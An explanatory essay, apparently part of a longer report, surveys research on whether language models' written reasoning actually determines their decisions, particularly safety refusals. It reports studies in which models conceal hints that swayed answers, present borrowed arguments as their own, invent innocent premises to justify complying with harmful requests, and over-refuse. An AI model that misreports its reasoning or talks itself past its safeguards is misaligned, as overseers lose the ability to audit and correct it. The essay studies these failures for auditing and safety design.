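The written reasoning often did not determine the model's answer. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 28% of the algebra problems right and 96% of the easiest science questions. It seems to have relied on its written steps mainly for problems it could not solve without them. Many refusals are more like the easy science questions, since In and colleagues found that reasoning models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when asked. The written argument for such a refusal may add little to a decision the model could have made without it.

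Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways other than through its stated content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the extra computing time alone did not help. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording.

Earlier work found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) offers another explanation, that larger models may already have the knowledge their reasoning contains and so give the same answer whether or not they write it out. A test that removes the reasoning would then partly measure the model's existing knowledge. Models also often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, according to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*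 (2026). In a template, this would be most likely to affect the later fields, which usually include the objection and the reply to it.

### Do newer models mention what influenced them?

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the planted-hint test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. They counted only the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty.

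Young tested twelve open models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs in all. Individual models mentioned the hints that changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and training and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The average was 53.9% when the hint was that the user favoured an answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A developer who stores only the final answers would therefore lose most of this evidence.

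These percentages depend on the method used to measure them. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports that three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The methods disagreed most when the hint was a user's opinion. In 883 of those cases, one method judged the reasoning faithful and another judged it unfaithful, while the reverse happened in only 2. Almost all of the disagreement was over whether the model had presented the hint as a reason or just mentioned it.

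A model can acknowledge a bad hint and still follow it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical questions with hints towards wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell from 89% to 20%. It acknowledged the hint in 51 cases, but chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it did so. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never acknowledged the hint, and chose the hinted answer 74% and 85% of the time. A reviewer would have seen a warning in about half of Claude's records and in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

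All of these tests are open to the objection that a model that leaves out the hint may still rely on the reasons it writes. For instance, the hint may suggest a line of argument that then leads to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reproduces the usual result, with at least 80% of cases counted as unfaithful, but disputes that an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning unfaithful. In Barez and colleagues' terms, such an account is incomplete, but its steps may still be causally relevant. An incomplete account is still a problem for an auditor, because the missing cause could be the one that matters in the next case.

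A newer paper, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026), reports a more encouraging result. It tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions that each model could already answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer in the text around the question. Complex hints gave a rule, such as a piece of modular arithmetic, that the model had to apply to get the wrong answer. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they would have chosen it with no hint, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's increase was only 5 points, and most of the other models were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but nearly always mentioned them.

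The likely reason, which Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025, is that a model must write out any calculation too long to do internally. The experiment can't rule out that models are instead less willing to follow a hint once they have spelled it out. Models also wrote out many calculations they could have done internally, so necessity can't be the only reason they write calculations out.

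This suggests that records of safety judgments will be most informative about hard cases. A model can refuse a request that names a poison without calculating anything, so its stated reason may have played no part in the decision. But to work out what twenty steps by a software agent would achieve together, the model probably has to write down some of its reasoning, which a reviewer can read.

Training also affects how openly a model reports an influence. Dhoot and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. After learning to imitate examples, the model followed many hints but usually described the conflict and said it was giving in. After further training on preferred answers, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that argument as its own. The study covers only one model family, but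 the later version would be harder to audit despite making fewer mistakes.

### Editing a structured record

Most of this evidence concerns free-form text. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested structured records, which developers like partly because a person can correct them. If a doctor changes one item on a diagnostic checklist, for example, the diagnosis should change to match. The researchers checked whether models' decisions follow such corrections, using twelve open models and four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the record into a decision.

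In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In the other tasks, it answers yes-or-no questions to check a claim, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or traces a short program line by line to predict its output. The researchers first had the model produce a record of this work and a decision. They then edited the record, showed it to the model as if the model had written it, and asked for only the decision. In each task, a fixed rule links the record to the decision, so every edited record implies exactly one correct decision.

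Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, a correct trace includes the intermediate value 4, and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, a model that relies on the trace should answer 14, while an answer of 8 means the model computed the result from the program instead.

Two scores summarise the results. Let t be the record, y the model's decision and C(t) the decision that the record implies, and let an asterisk mark the versions after the edit. Over N cases,

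self-consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[C(tᵢ) = yᵢ]

strong faithfulness = (1/N) Σ 1[C(tᵢ) = yᵢ and C(tᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Unlike self-consistency, strong faithfulness also requires the decision to follow the edit. Suppose a model grades five students:

| Student | True items in the model's checklist | Model's grade | True items after the edit | Model's new grade |
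|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The original grade matches the checklist for everyone but Eve, so self-consistency is 4/5, or 0.8. Only Ana's and Carla's grades match both before and after the edit, so strong faithfulness is 2/5, or 0.4. Ben's and Dev's original grades also matched, but the edit showed that the model wasn't using their checklists. Eve's new grade follows the edited checklist, but she doesn't count toward strong faithfulness because her original grade didn't match.

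Averaged over the twelve models and rounded, the real scores were:

| Task | Self-consistency | Strong faithfulness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Checking claims | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 |
| Checking statements against tables | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Tracing programs | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 |

Somov and colleagues put the three large gaps at 18 to 23 points, which is consistent with the averages when the largest model is excluded. The gap on tables is small because the models' decisions seldom matched their own queries to begin with, so the match rate had little room to fall.

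The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest gap. On program traces, its self-consistency was 0.74, the best of the twelve models, but its strong faithfulness was only 0.16. An auditor who compared stored traces with stored answers would have trusted this model most. It probably read code well enough to work out the output without the trace. On chemistry grading, where a model needs the checklist to get the total, the larger models had gaps of only about 6 to 13 points. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern in free-form reasoning.

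Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error into a correct record than one that repaired a wrong record. If the same holds for safety judgments, correcting a false entry may not change a bad decision, while a false entry added to a good record may well make the decision worse. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the repaired records were all ones the model had originally got wrong, so they probably involved harder cases.

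### Instructions, training and an outside tool

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to warn the model that someone might have edited the record and tell it that the record took priority. The strongest version told the model to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. Average strong faithfulness rose by only about 3 points on chemistry grading and 6 on checking claims, but the effect varied widely between models. On claims, one 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.50 to 0.76, while the largest model's fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

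They also trained two models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, teaching them to prefer the one that followed the edited record over the one that stuck to the original decision. This helped more, but unevenly. Qwen-3 8B's strong faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on program traces. On claims it fell from 0.31 to 0.29, while accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93. A developer who measured only accuracy and consistency on claims would have concluded that the training worked very well.

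In the third remedy, the model still wrote the record but then passed it to an external tool, which applied the fixed rule and returned the decision. In tests on eight models, the gap between the two scores mostly fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were two small models on chemistry grading, which had trouble copying the checklist into the tool and had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18.

Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of applying the rule, such as adding up a checklist correctly. That difficulty can't explain the results on program traces, where the more capable models did worst, and they conclude that the models were bypassing the trace. The tool fixes both problems because it has access only to the record. This result shows that the model copies its reasons accurately and the software applies the rule to them, but not that the model has come to rely on those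 reasons.

With the tool, average accuracy over all twelve models fell from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on claims and from 40% to 30% on programs, but rose by one point on chemistry grading. Every fault in the record carries through to the tool's decision, whereas a model can ignore its own faulty record and still reach the right answer. Decisions made with the tool are therefore easier to trace but more often wrong, at least until the model writes better records. Some designers of safety systems accept this tradeoff and build the whole system around an external decision rule.

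Filling in a checklist before answering reduced the share of claims that eleven of the models got right, from an average of 82% to about 61%.

### What would a good edit test for safety measure?

These results don't transfer directly to current models or to safety. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning and tested no models newer than 2025. A model that can think before it answers might notice the edit and either work through its consequences or reject it. The tested models could do neither because they had to give their decision immediately after the edited record.

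A bigger difficulty is that safety decisions rarely follow from the fields of a record by a fixed rule. In the example of the son who wants to hide sleeping medicine in his mother's tea, suppose a tester changes the expected harm from "overdose or a fall" to "none". Strong faithfulness would then require the assistant to state a dose, even though the son's message, which the assistant can also use, shows that the entry is false. A model that ignores the entry and refuses would be behaving well but would fail the test. Training a model to pass would make it rely on whatever appears in its record, including text that an attacker put there.

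Testers could avoid this by measuring two things separately. One is whether the decision depends on entries whose content the request doesn't determine. Suppose a nurse in a care home asks an assistant how to mix a resident's medicine into food, and the assistant has looked up the care plan. The tester removes the lookup result from the conversation, so that only the record states whether a doctor approved hiding the medicine in food. The tester then compares the assistant's replies when the entry says a doctor approved and when it says no doctor did. Both versions fit everything else the assistant can see, but they call for different decisions, so an assistant that gives the same reply to both isn't using the entry.

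The other question is whether the model rejects entries that the request contradicts, such as "none" for the harm to the mother. Here the decision should stay the same, and the model should say why it rejected the entry. If it silently ignores the entry, the auditor won't know there is something to check. The format therefore has to let the model write after the edit, as Han and colleagues do when they insert a passage into a model's reasoning.

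The test also needs a control, because any disturbance of the text can change a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that must decide whether to step in or hold back. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but much of this came from breaking the expected format. After a comparison with neutral filler text had removed that effect, the content of the reasoning had only a modest influence. For a safety record, the tester could reword an entry without changing its meaning and compare:

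effect of the entry = share of decisions that change when its meaning changes − share that change when only its wording changes

If 58% of decisions change after a change in meaning and 6% after a rewording, the effect is 52 percentage points. The tester should run each version several times, since the same model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Some refusals rest on two reasons that are each sufficient, so it helps to edit those entries together as well as one at a time. The tester also needs to score edits that should lead to a refusal separately from edits that should lead to an answer, because a model that responds only to the first kind will over-refuse, while one that responds only to the second can be persuaded to help when it should refuse.

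Even a careful text edit may overstate how much a model uses its stated reasons. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with changes to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The models had to follow chains of two to six made-up facts, stating each link. For a model with 4 billion parameters, editing a stated link changed the final answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the activations at that link, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%. The difference was largest, at about 20 points, on the easiest chains. A smaller model relied on its stated links much less as the chains grew longer, with the figure for replaced activations falling from 68% with two links to 30% with six. The models are small, the task is artificial, and only the text edit leaves a change the model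 can see. Still, a safety auditor would do well to treat the score from a text edit as an upper limit.

An auditor also cannot rely on correct decisions in place of the test. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how far each step depended on earlier text that it did not logically need. On maths and multi-step questions, this hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, and more closely related to how uncertain the model was about its answer.

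### When a model recognises harm and helps anyway

Two studies from October 2025 examined the link between reasons and decisions in safety judgments, though in free-form reasoning rather than templates. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a reasoning model's activations how likely the model is to refuse a harmful request. In models with weak safety training, the estimate rose during reasoning and levelled off near the value found in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply, and the model complied. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

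The probe may partly detect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones. But they traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful replies to below 10%, which suggests that the drop affects the decision. Safety training on just 700 examples, chosen because the drop was largest in them, cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in another.

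A template could help catch this failure, since a safeguard like the one suggested for AuditPlan would hold back a reply that contradicts a "refuse" verdict. The failure would be harder to catch if the drop came before the verdict field, because the model might then write "answer" and comply, and its reply would match the verdict. A reviewer would have to notice that the verdict doesn't fit the harm stated above it.

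In the other study, the written reasons did seem to influence the decision, but they were false. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason about maths or code often invented innocent explanations for harmful requests. Asked for help stealing shop customers' card details, for instance, a model might suppose that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not said so. In more than 85% of such cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests before this training and 60% to 95% after it. Invented explanations appeared in the reasoning behind roughly 20% to 60% of these harmful replies, depending on the model.

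Yong and Bach tested whether the premises mattered in 102 cases from one model. They stopped the model after it wrote an invented premise, made it rewrite the sentence until the premise was gone, and compared the activations. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either. When they pushed the perceived harm back up after an invented premise, the model refused more often. This is good evidence that the premises contributed to the model's compliance, although the rewriting test measured the model's internal state and not its final reply.

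A record can therefore accurately state why the model complied and still fail to justify the decision. Unsupported reasons are easier to spot in a template than in free prose. If the model writes "The user is a security professional" in a field for facts, a reviewer can check that claim against the conversation. If the field requires the user's exact words and the user never said this, the model will have nothing to quote. In a long paragraph, the same claim may first appear as "maybe the user is…" and be treated as fact three sentences later.

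However, an invented premise doesn't reliably indicate a wrong decision. After the researchers added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe outputs still contained an innocent explanation that the model had made up. In those cases, the premise evidently didn't determine the decision. An auditor who investigated every invented premise would find a false statement each time, but would often find that the model had still been right to refuse.

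### Can training create the link?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tried to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning. With x for the request, t for the written reasons and y for the decision, a model normally draws its decision from p(y | x, t), so it can look back at the request and bypass its reasons. The aim of CASE is to make

p(y | x, t) = p(y | t)

which means that the request affects the decision only through the written reasons. The method trains the model on four kinds of example:

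- an ordinary question with correct reasoning and the correct answer;
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, and that answer;
- a question with a misleading cue added, but with the original reasoning and answer;
- the original reasoning and answer with the question removed.

The model learns to write reasoning only from the ordinary examples. It uses the other three only to learn which answer should follow from the reasoning it is given. When the trained model is in use, CASE also lets it read the question only while it reasons, so it has to answer from the reasoning.

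Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions about science, logic and general knowledge. They combined four measures of faithfulness into one score, including whether the answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning. CASE had the best combined score in all twelve pairings of model and question set, on average 37% higher than the score of the best rival method in each. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, almost exactly the same as for those rival methods.

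Most of the gain came from the block, not the training. For Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions, the combined score was 0.17 initially, 0.22 with the training alone, 0.63 with the block alone and 0.65 with both. Some of this improvement is built into the measure, because replacing the reasoning with dots is bound to do more damage when the answer can't draw directly on the question. The block is also incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the model's activations at each reasoning step still carry information about the question that may not appear in the words. On one set of true-or-false questions, where the block left the statement to be judged visible, Llama's answers became more dependent on the question. When the researchers swapped the question but kept the reasoning, 48% of its answers changed, up from 38% before CASE.

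*CRoS* (2026) pursues the same goal with a reward based on scrambled reasoning. It tests the result by checking whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a misleading hint that changed its answer.

Neither method was designed for safety judgments. In that setting, a reply to a user is longer than a multiple-choice answer and needs details from the request, so a developer could probably apply the block only to the verdict field. More seriously, a model that decides only from its record can't check the record against the request. CASE even rewards the model for following reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. If the record for the card theft request wrongly described the user as a security professional, a verdict based only on that record would be to help. The developer would need a separate check, such as a second model or a person, to compare the recorded facts with the request before the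 verdict took effect.

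## Can the verdict be calculated from the stated reasons?

A developer can also have a separate program, rather than the model, calculate the verdict, as Somov and colleagues did with their external tool, though this usually reduces accuracy. The model fills in the fields and the program applies a fixed, visible rule to them, so the verdict necessarily depends on the record. Anyone with the record and the rule can repeat the calculation, or change an entry and see whether the verdict changes.

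The tasks in those tests had an obvious rule for calculating the verdict, such as adding up a checklist. Safety judgments have no agreed rule, so designers have to invent one. Some add up weighted harms and benefits, while others combine the strengths of arguments for and against.

### SafetyAnalyst

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, built a system that screens requests before an assistant answers them. It assumes that the assistant will give a helpful, detailed answer, and lists the consequences in a tree with these parts:

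- the stakeholders, meaning the people, groups and institutions that the answer could affect;
- the actions that could harm or benefit each stakeholder, with harmful actions sorted into 16 categories such as privacy and self-harm;
- the effects of each action, such as death, financial loss or access to accurate information;
- three labels for each effect: its likelihood (low, medium or high), its severity (minor, significant, substantial or major) and whether it is immediate or comes later.

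Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote trees for about 19,000 requests. Li and colleagues then trained two models with 8 billion parameters to imitate them, one for harms and one for benefits. Neither gives a verdict. A formula adds up all the effects in the tree to produce a harmfulness score:

H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(severity) × W(timing)

γ is 1 for a harm and a discount for a benefit. Benefits have an action weight of −1, so they lower the score. The system labels the request unsafe if H is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable numbers: 16 for the categories of harmful action, 5 for the likelihood and severity of harms, 5 for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and 2 discounts, one for later effects and one for benefits.

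Suppose a user asks how to open a padlock without its key, and the tree contains only two harms and one benefit. With invented weights, the calculation is:

| Effect | Action | Likelihood | Severity | Timing | γ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's bicycle is stolen | 0.6 (crime) | 0.1 (low) | 0.5 (significant) | 0.5 (later) | 1 | +0.015 |
| A flatmate's private papers are read | 0.4 (privacy) | 0.1 (low) | 0.5 (significant) | 0.5 (later) | 1 | +0.010 |
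| The user gets back into her own shed | −1 | 1 (high) | 0.5 (significant) | 1 (immediate) | 0.1 | −0.050 |

The total is −0.025, so the request counts as safe. If the model had rated the theft as medium (a weight of 0.5) instead of low, the theft would contribute 0.075, the total would be +0.035, and the request would count as unsafe. Lowering the benefit discount from 0.1 to 0.04 would also reverse the verdict.

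Li and colleagues fitted the real weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, searching for the values between 0 and 1 that best predicted which requests were harmful. A developer with other priorities could fit the weights to different labels or set them directly.

### What do the weights reveal?

A benefit counted for only about 7.6% as much as a harm, so it took about 13 benefits to balance one harm with the same ratings. An assistant that judged the question about dangerous cleaning products this way would need to expect many prevented accidents to offset each possible poisoning. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels in WildJailbreak may give too little weight to helpfulness.

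The benefit weight may also be low because the fitting gives more weight to whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and benefits hardly do. The average tree sizes imply roughly 205 benefits for a harmful request and 184 for a harmless one, compared with about 211 harms for a harmful request and 89 for a harmless one. The benefit weight could therefore be low even if the people who labelled the requests cared a great deal about benefits. The same caution applies to the action weights, where defamation ranked highest, ahead of child harm and self-harm. That ranking would be hard to defend as a moral judgment, but an auditor can see it and object to it.

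Other weights underrate rare disasters. Effects with a likelihood under 30%, classed as low, counted for almost nothing. Significant, substantial and major harms counted equally, although "significant" is defined to cover reversible harm and "major" to cover catastrophe. A request with a 5% chance of helping to start an epidemic would therefore hardly raise the score. An ordinary classifier could have the same flaw without anybody knowing, but a SafetyAnalyst developer can find it by reading the weights and correct it.

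Li and colleagues also shuffled each kind of label at random to see how much that kind mattered. On the ordinary requests in one test set, shuffling the likelihoods lowered the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 90.9 to 82.0. Shuffling the severities lowered it only to 90.7. A reviewer could therefore correct many severity labels with little effect on the verdicts.

The formula has no weights for kinds of effect. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial loss, but none of the 28 numbers is a weight for financial loss, so the developer would have to add one. In their worked example, the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scores −0.05, just on the safe side, and its largest benefits count for 0.13 each. If the 7.6% were a simple multiplier, no benefit could count for more than 0.076. Because the rule is visible, readers can at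 least spot such a discrepancy.

### Is the calculated verdict accurate?

F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged requests that are really unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe requests that the system flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.81 for SafetyAnalyst and just under 0.72 for WildGuard, the best rival moderation system. GPT-4, a general model that they asked directly for a verdict, scored slightly higher than both. The table gives the scores as percentages.

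| Test set | Requests | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average, weighted by size | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

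SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which supplies more than half the requests. WildGuard missed unsafe requests there in several languages, including Tamil and Marathi. If every row had equal weight, WildGuard would lead slightly, 87.0 to 86.6.

The average is also a poor measure of over-refusal. Only WildGuardTest includes safe requests, so a system that flagged everything would score 100 on the other four sets. WildGuard did better than SafetyAnalyst on both parts of WildGuardTest. Overall, SafetyAnalyst is about as accurate as its rivals of the time, which is respectable for a system that exposes its whole calculation, but accuracy isn't a reason to prefer it.

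Newer moderation models are harder to compare with SafetyAnalyst. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests WildGuard alongside later systems such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, but does not include SafetyAnalyst. Its test sets mix safe and unsafe requests, and it reports the two kinds of error separately, which would be a fairer test of SafetyAnalyst too. Some newer models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input each time they run. A developer can change the standard these models apply by editing a paragraph, which weakens one of SafetyAnalyst's advantages, although how to apply the policy is still left to the model.

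### What people made of the trees

A correct calculation from bad entries gives a bad verdict, so Li and colleagues asked 126 paid annotators whether the entries were plausible. For the trees written by SafetyAnalyst's own models, they approved the following shares, leaving out "unsure" answers:

| Entry | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Severity or extent | 70.0% | 59.8% |
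| Likelihood | 73.4% | 65.9% |
| Timing | 76.5% | 74.2% |

The annotators also approved 76.5% of the stakeholders. Li and colleagues describe this as broad agreement, but the annotators rejected nearly half of the harmful effects. The verdicts are much better than the entries behind them, probably because many errors cancel out in a long sum, but that doesn't help a reader who checks single entries.

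The trees are also long, which makes them harder to check. The average tree for a harmful request contains about 15 stakeholders and more than 400 effects, each with three labels. Producing it took 6.1 seconds, or about half that if the two models ran in parallel, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard. A reviewer could sort the effects by their contribution and read only the largest, as Li and colleagues do in the phishing example. The reviewer would then see which listed effects determined the verdict, but not which effects the model left out.

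When SafetyAnalyst assessed a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, it left out the physical harm to the babies, even though honey can give infants botulism. Adjusting the weights can't fix this omission, because the formula applies them only to harms that have been listed.

Adding up effects also makes the score depend on how finely the model divides them. Two of the three largest benefits in the phishing example are the same gain in knowledge by the same businesses, reached through different actions. The models that wrote the training trees differed greatly in this. For harmful requests, GPT-4o's averages imply more than 400 harmful effects per tree, while Gemini's imply fewer than 130. So weights fitted to one model's trees may give wrong verdicts on another's, and a developer who replaces the model should refit them.

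*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, tested how well such fields capture people's views of harm. In it, 100 people rated 150 mostly borderline requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. SafetyAnalyst's actions and effects, together with the values at stake and an intended harm level, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Child harm and self-harm were associated with higher ratings. Psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones, although in SafetyAnalyst's formula any harm can only raise the score. People disagreed most about moderately to highly harmful requests. No single set of weights could match everyone's ratings, but a developer who makes the weights visible has to state whose view the system follows.

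Li and colleagues accept that adding up harms and benefits isn't enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may have no common scale. SafetyAnalyst also assesses only one reply, full compliance. It would help with the question about the elevator in a burning building only if the developer also had it score a warning and a refusal and compared the three.

### Attack graphs

Another approach is to calculate which arguments survive criticism. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed treating arguments as points in a graph, with an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. The calculation ignores the arguments' content. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The resulting set of accepted arguments is called the grounded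 extension.

In the case of the son who wants to hide sleeping medicine in his mother's tea, argument A is that the assistant should refuse because she has not agreed. Argument B, that doctors sometimes approve hiding medicine, attacks A. Argument C, that nobody in the conversation has mentioned a doctor, attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the calculation accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. If the son then shows a doctor's written approval, this adds an argument that defeats C, so the calculation accepts B and rejects A.

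Graphs like this can also apply precedents. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses credit card applications as an example. One past applicant with a limited credit history was rejected. Another had a limited credit history and a low income, but also a stable job, and was approved. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval is discarded because its facts don't match hers, so she is rejected like the first applicant. In the paper's experiments, a language model extracted the facts and the graph was used to calculate the outcome. This beat giving a language model everything in one prompt only when the new case involved many factors. A developer could treat past safety judgments as precedents in the same way, at the risk of repeating old mistakes.

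### Scoring the arguments for and against

Dung's graphs accept or reject arguments outright, but reasons for and against a safety decision often vary in strength. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. A language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, and can add arguments for and against each of those. It then rates how convincing each argument is. A formula called DF-QuAD combines these ratings into a final strength for the claim, and the system accepts the claim if that strength is above 0.5.

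For arguments on the same side with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

or 0 if there are none. Let v₀ be the claim's starting strength, s the combined strength of its supporters and a that of its attackers. The claim's final strength is

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if s is at least a

v₀ − v₀(a − s) if a is greater than s

The stronger side thus moves the claim part of the way towards 1 or 0.

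Suppose the claim that the assistant should explain how to open the padlock starts at a neutral strength of 0.5. One supporting argument is that the user says the shed is hers (0.6), and another is that hobby videos already show the method (0.5). Their combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The opposing argument is that she may be a thief, which the model rates at 0.9. The final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, so the assistant refuses.

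A reviewer may think that 0.9 is far too high, since nothing in the conversation suggests theft, and lower it to 0.5. Alternatively, the reviewer can leave the rating alone and add a new argument against it, such as a receipt for the lock in the user's name, with a strength of 0.7. This reduces the argument about theft to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.27. Either change reverses the verdict:

| Change | Support | Attack | Final strength | Verdict |
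|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| Theft argument lowered to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Answer |
| Receipt added | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.765 | Answer |

Freedman and colleagues give a similar example, in which lowering a fallacious argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrects the system's verdict on a factual claim. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) have since built *ArgLLM-App*, a web tool in which people can view and contest such decisions. With free-form reasoning, a user can only tell the model that it is wrong and hope for a better answer.

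Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and that strengthening an argument against the claim never raises it. A change can still have no effect. For example, weakening one attacking argument makes no difference if another has a strength of 1. Another formula they discuss guarantees an effect in more cases, but the verdict still changes only if the claim's strength crosses 0.5.

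The formula also gives the same result regardless of who makes a change or why. A burglar could lower the theft argument to 0.5 as easily as the shed's owner could. A deployed assistant would have to restrict edits to trusted reviewers or require evidence for them. Carneades was built to handle the question of what standard of proof such evidence must meet.

### How much do the arguments contribute?

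Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on factual claims from three sets of questions, one of them medical. Half of the claims were true. In the simplest version, with one argument on each side, the averages over all models and sets work out as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 68% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 66% |
| Arguments, with that confidence as the starting strength | 66% |
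| Arguments, with a neutral starting strength of 0.5 | 60% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought, which is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence. But the arguments added almost nothing to that version's average accuracy. When the method started from neutral instead, so that the arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy fell to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On medical claims, GPT-4o, the largest model tested, scored 74% with this neutral start and 85% with chain of thought.

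The starting strength is the model's opinion of the claim. An auditor can see the number and calculate its influence, but the record contains no reason for it. Starting from 0.5 removes that opinion but leads to more wrong verdicts. The tests used older models and factual claims, so the increase in errors could be much smaller for safety judgments by current models, but a developer should measure it before relying on the arguments alone.

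### Who chooses and rates the reasons?

Even if a formula calculates the verdict from the record, something hidden may still influence what goes into the record. The assistant described earlier has a crude habit of refusing any message that contains the words "sleeping medicine". The same habit could lead it to rate every harm in such messages as highly likely. The formula would then refuse the woman who asks whether to take her own medicine with food, without any error in the calculation. An assistant that leans towards a verdict can also reach it by changing one label, as the padlock example shows, or by leaving out a harm.

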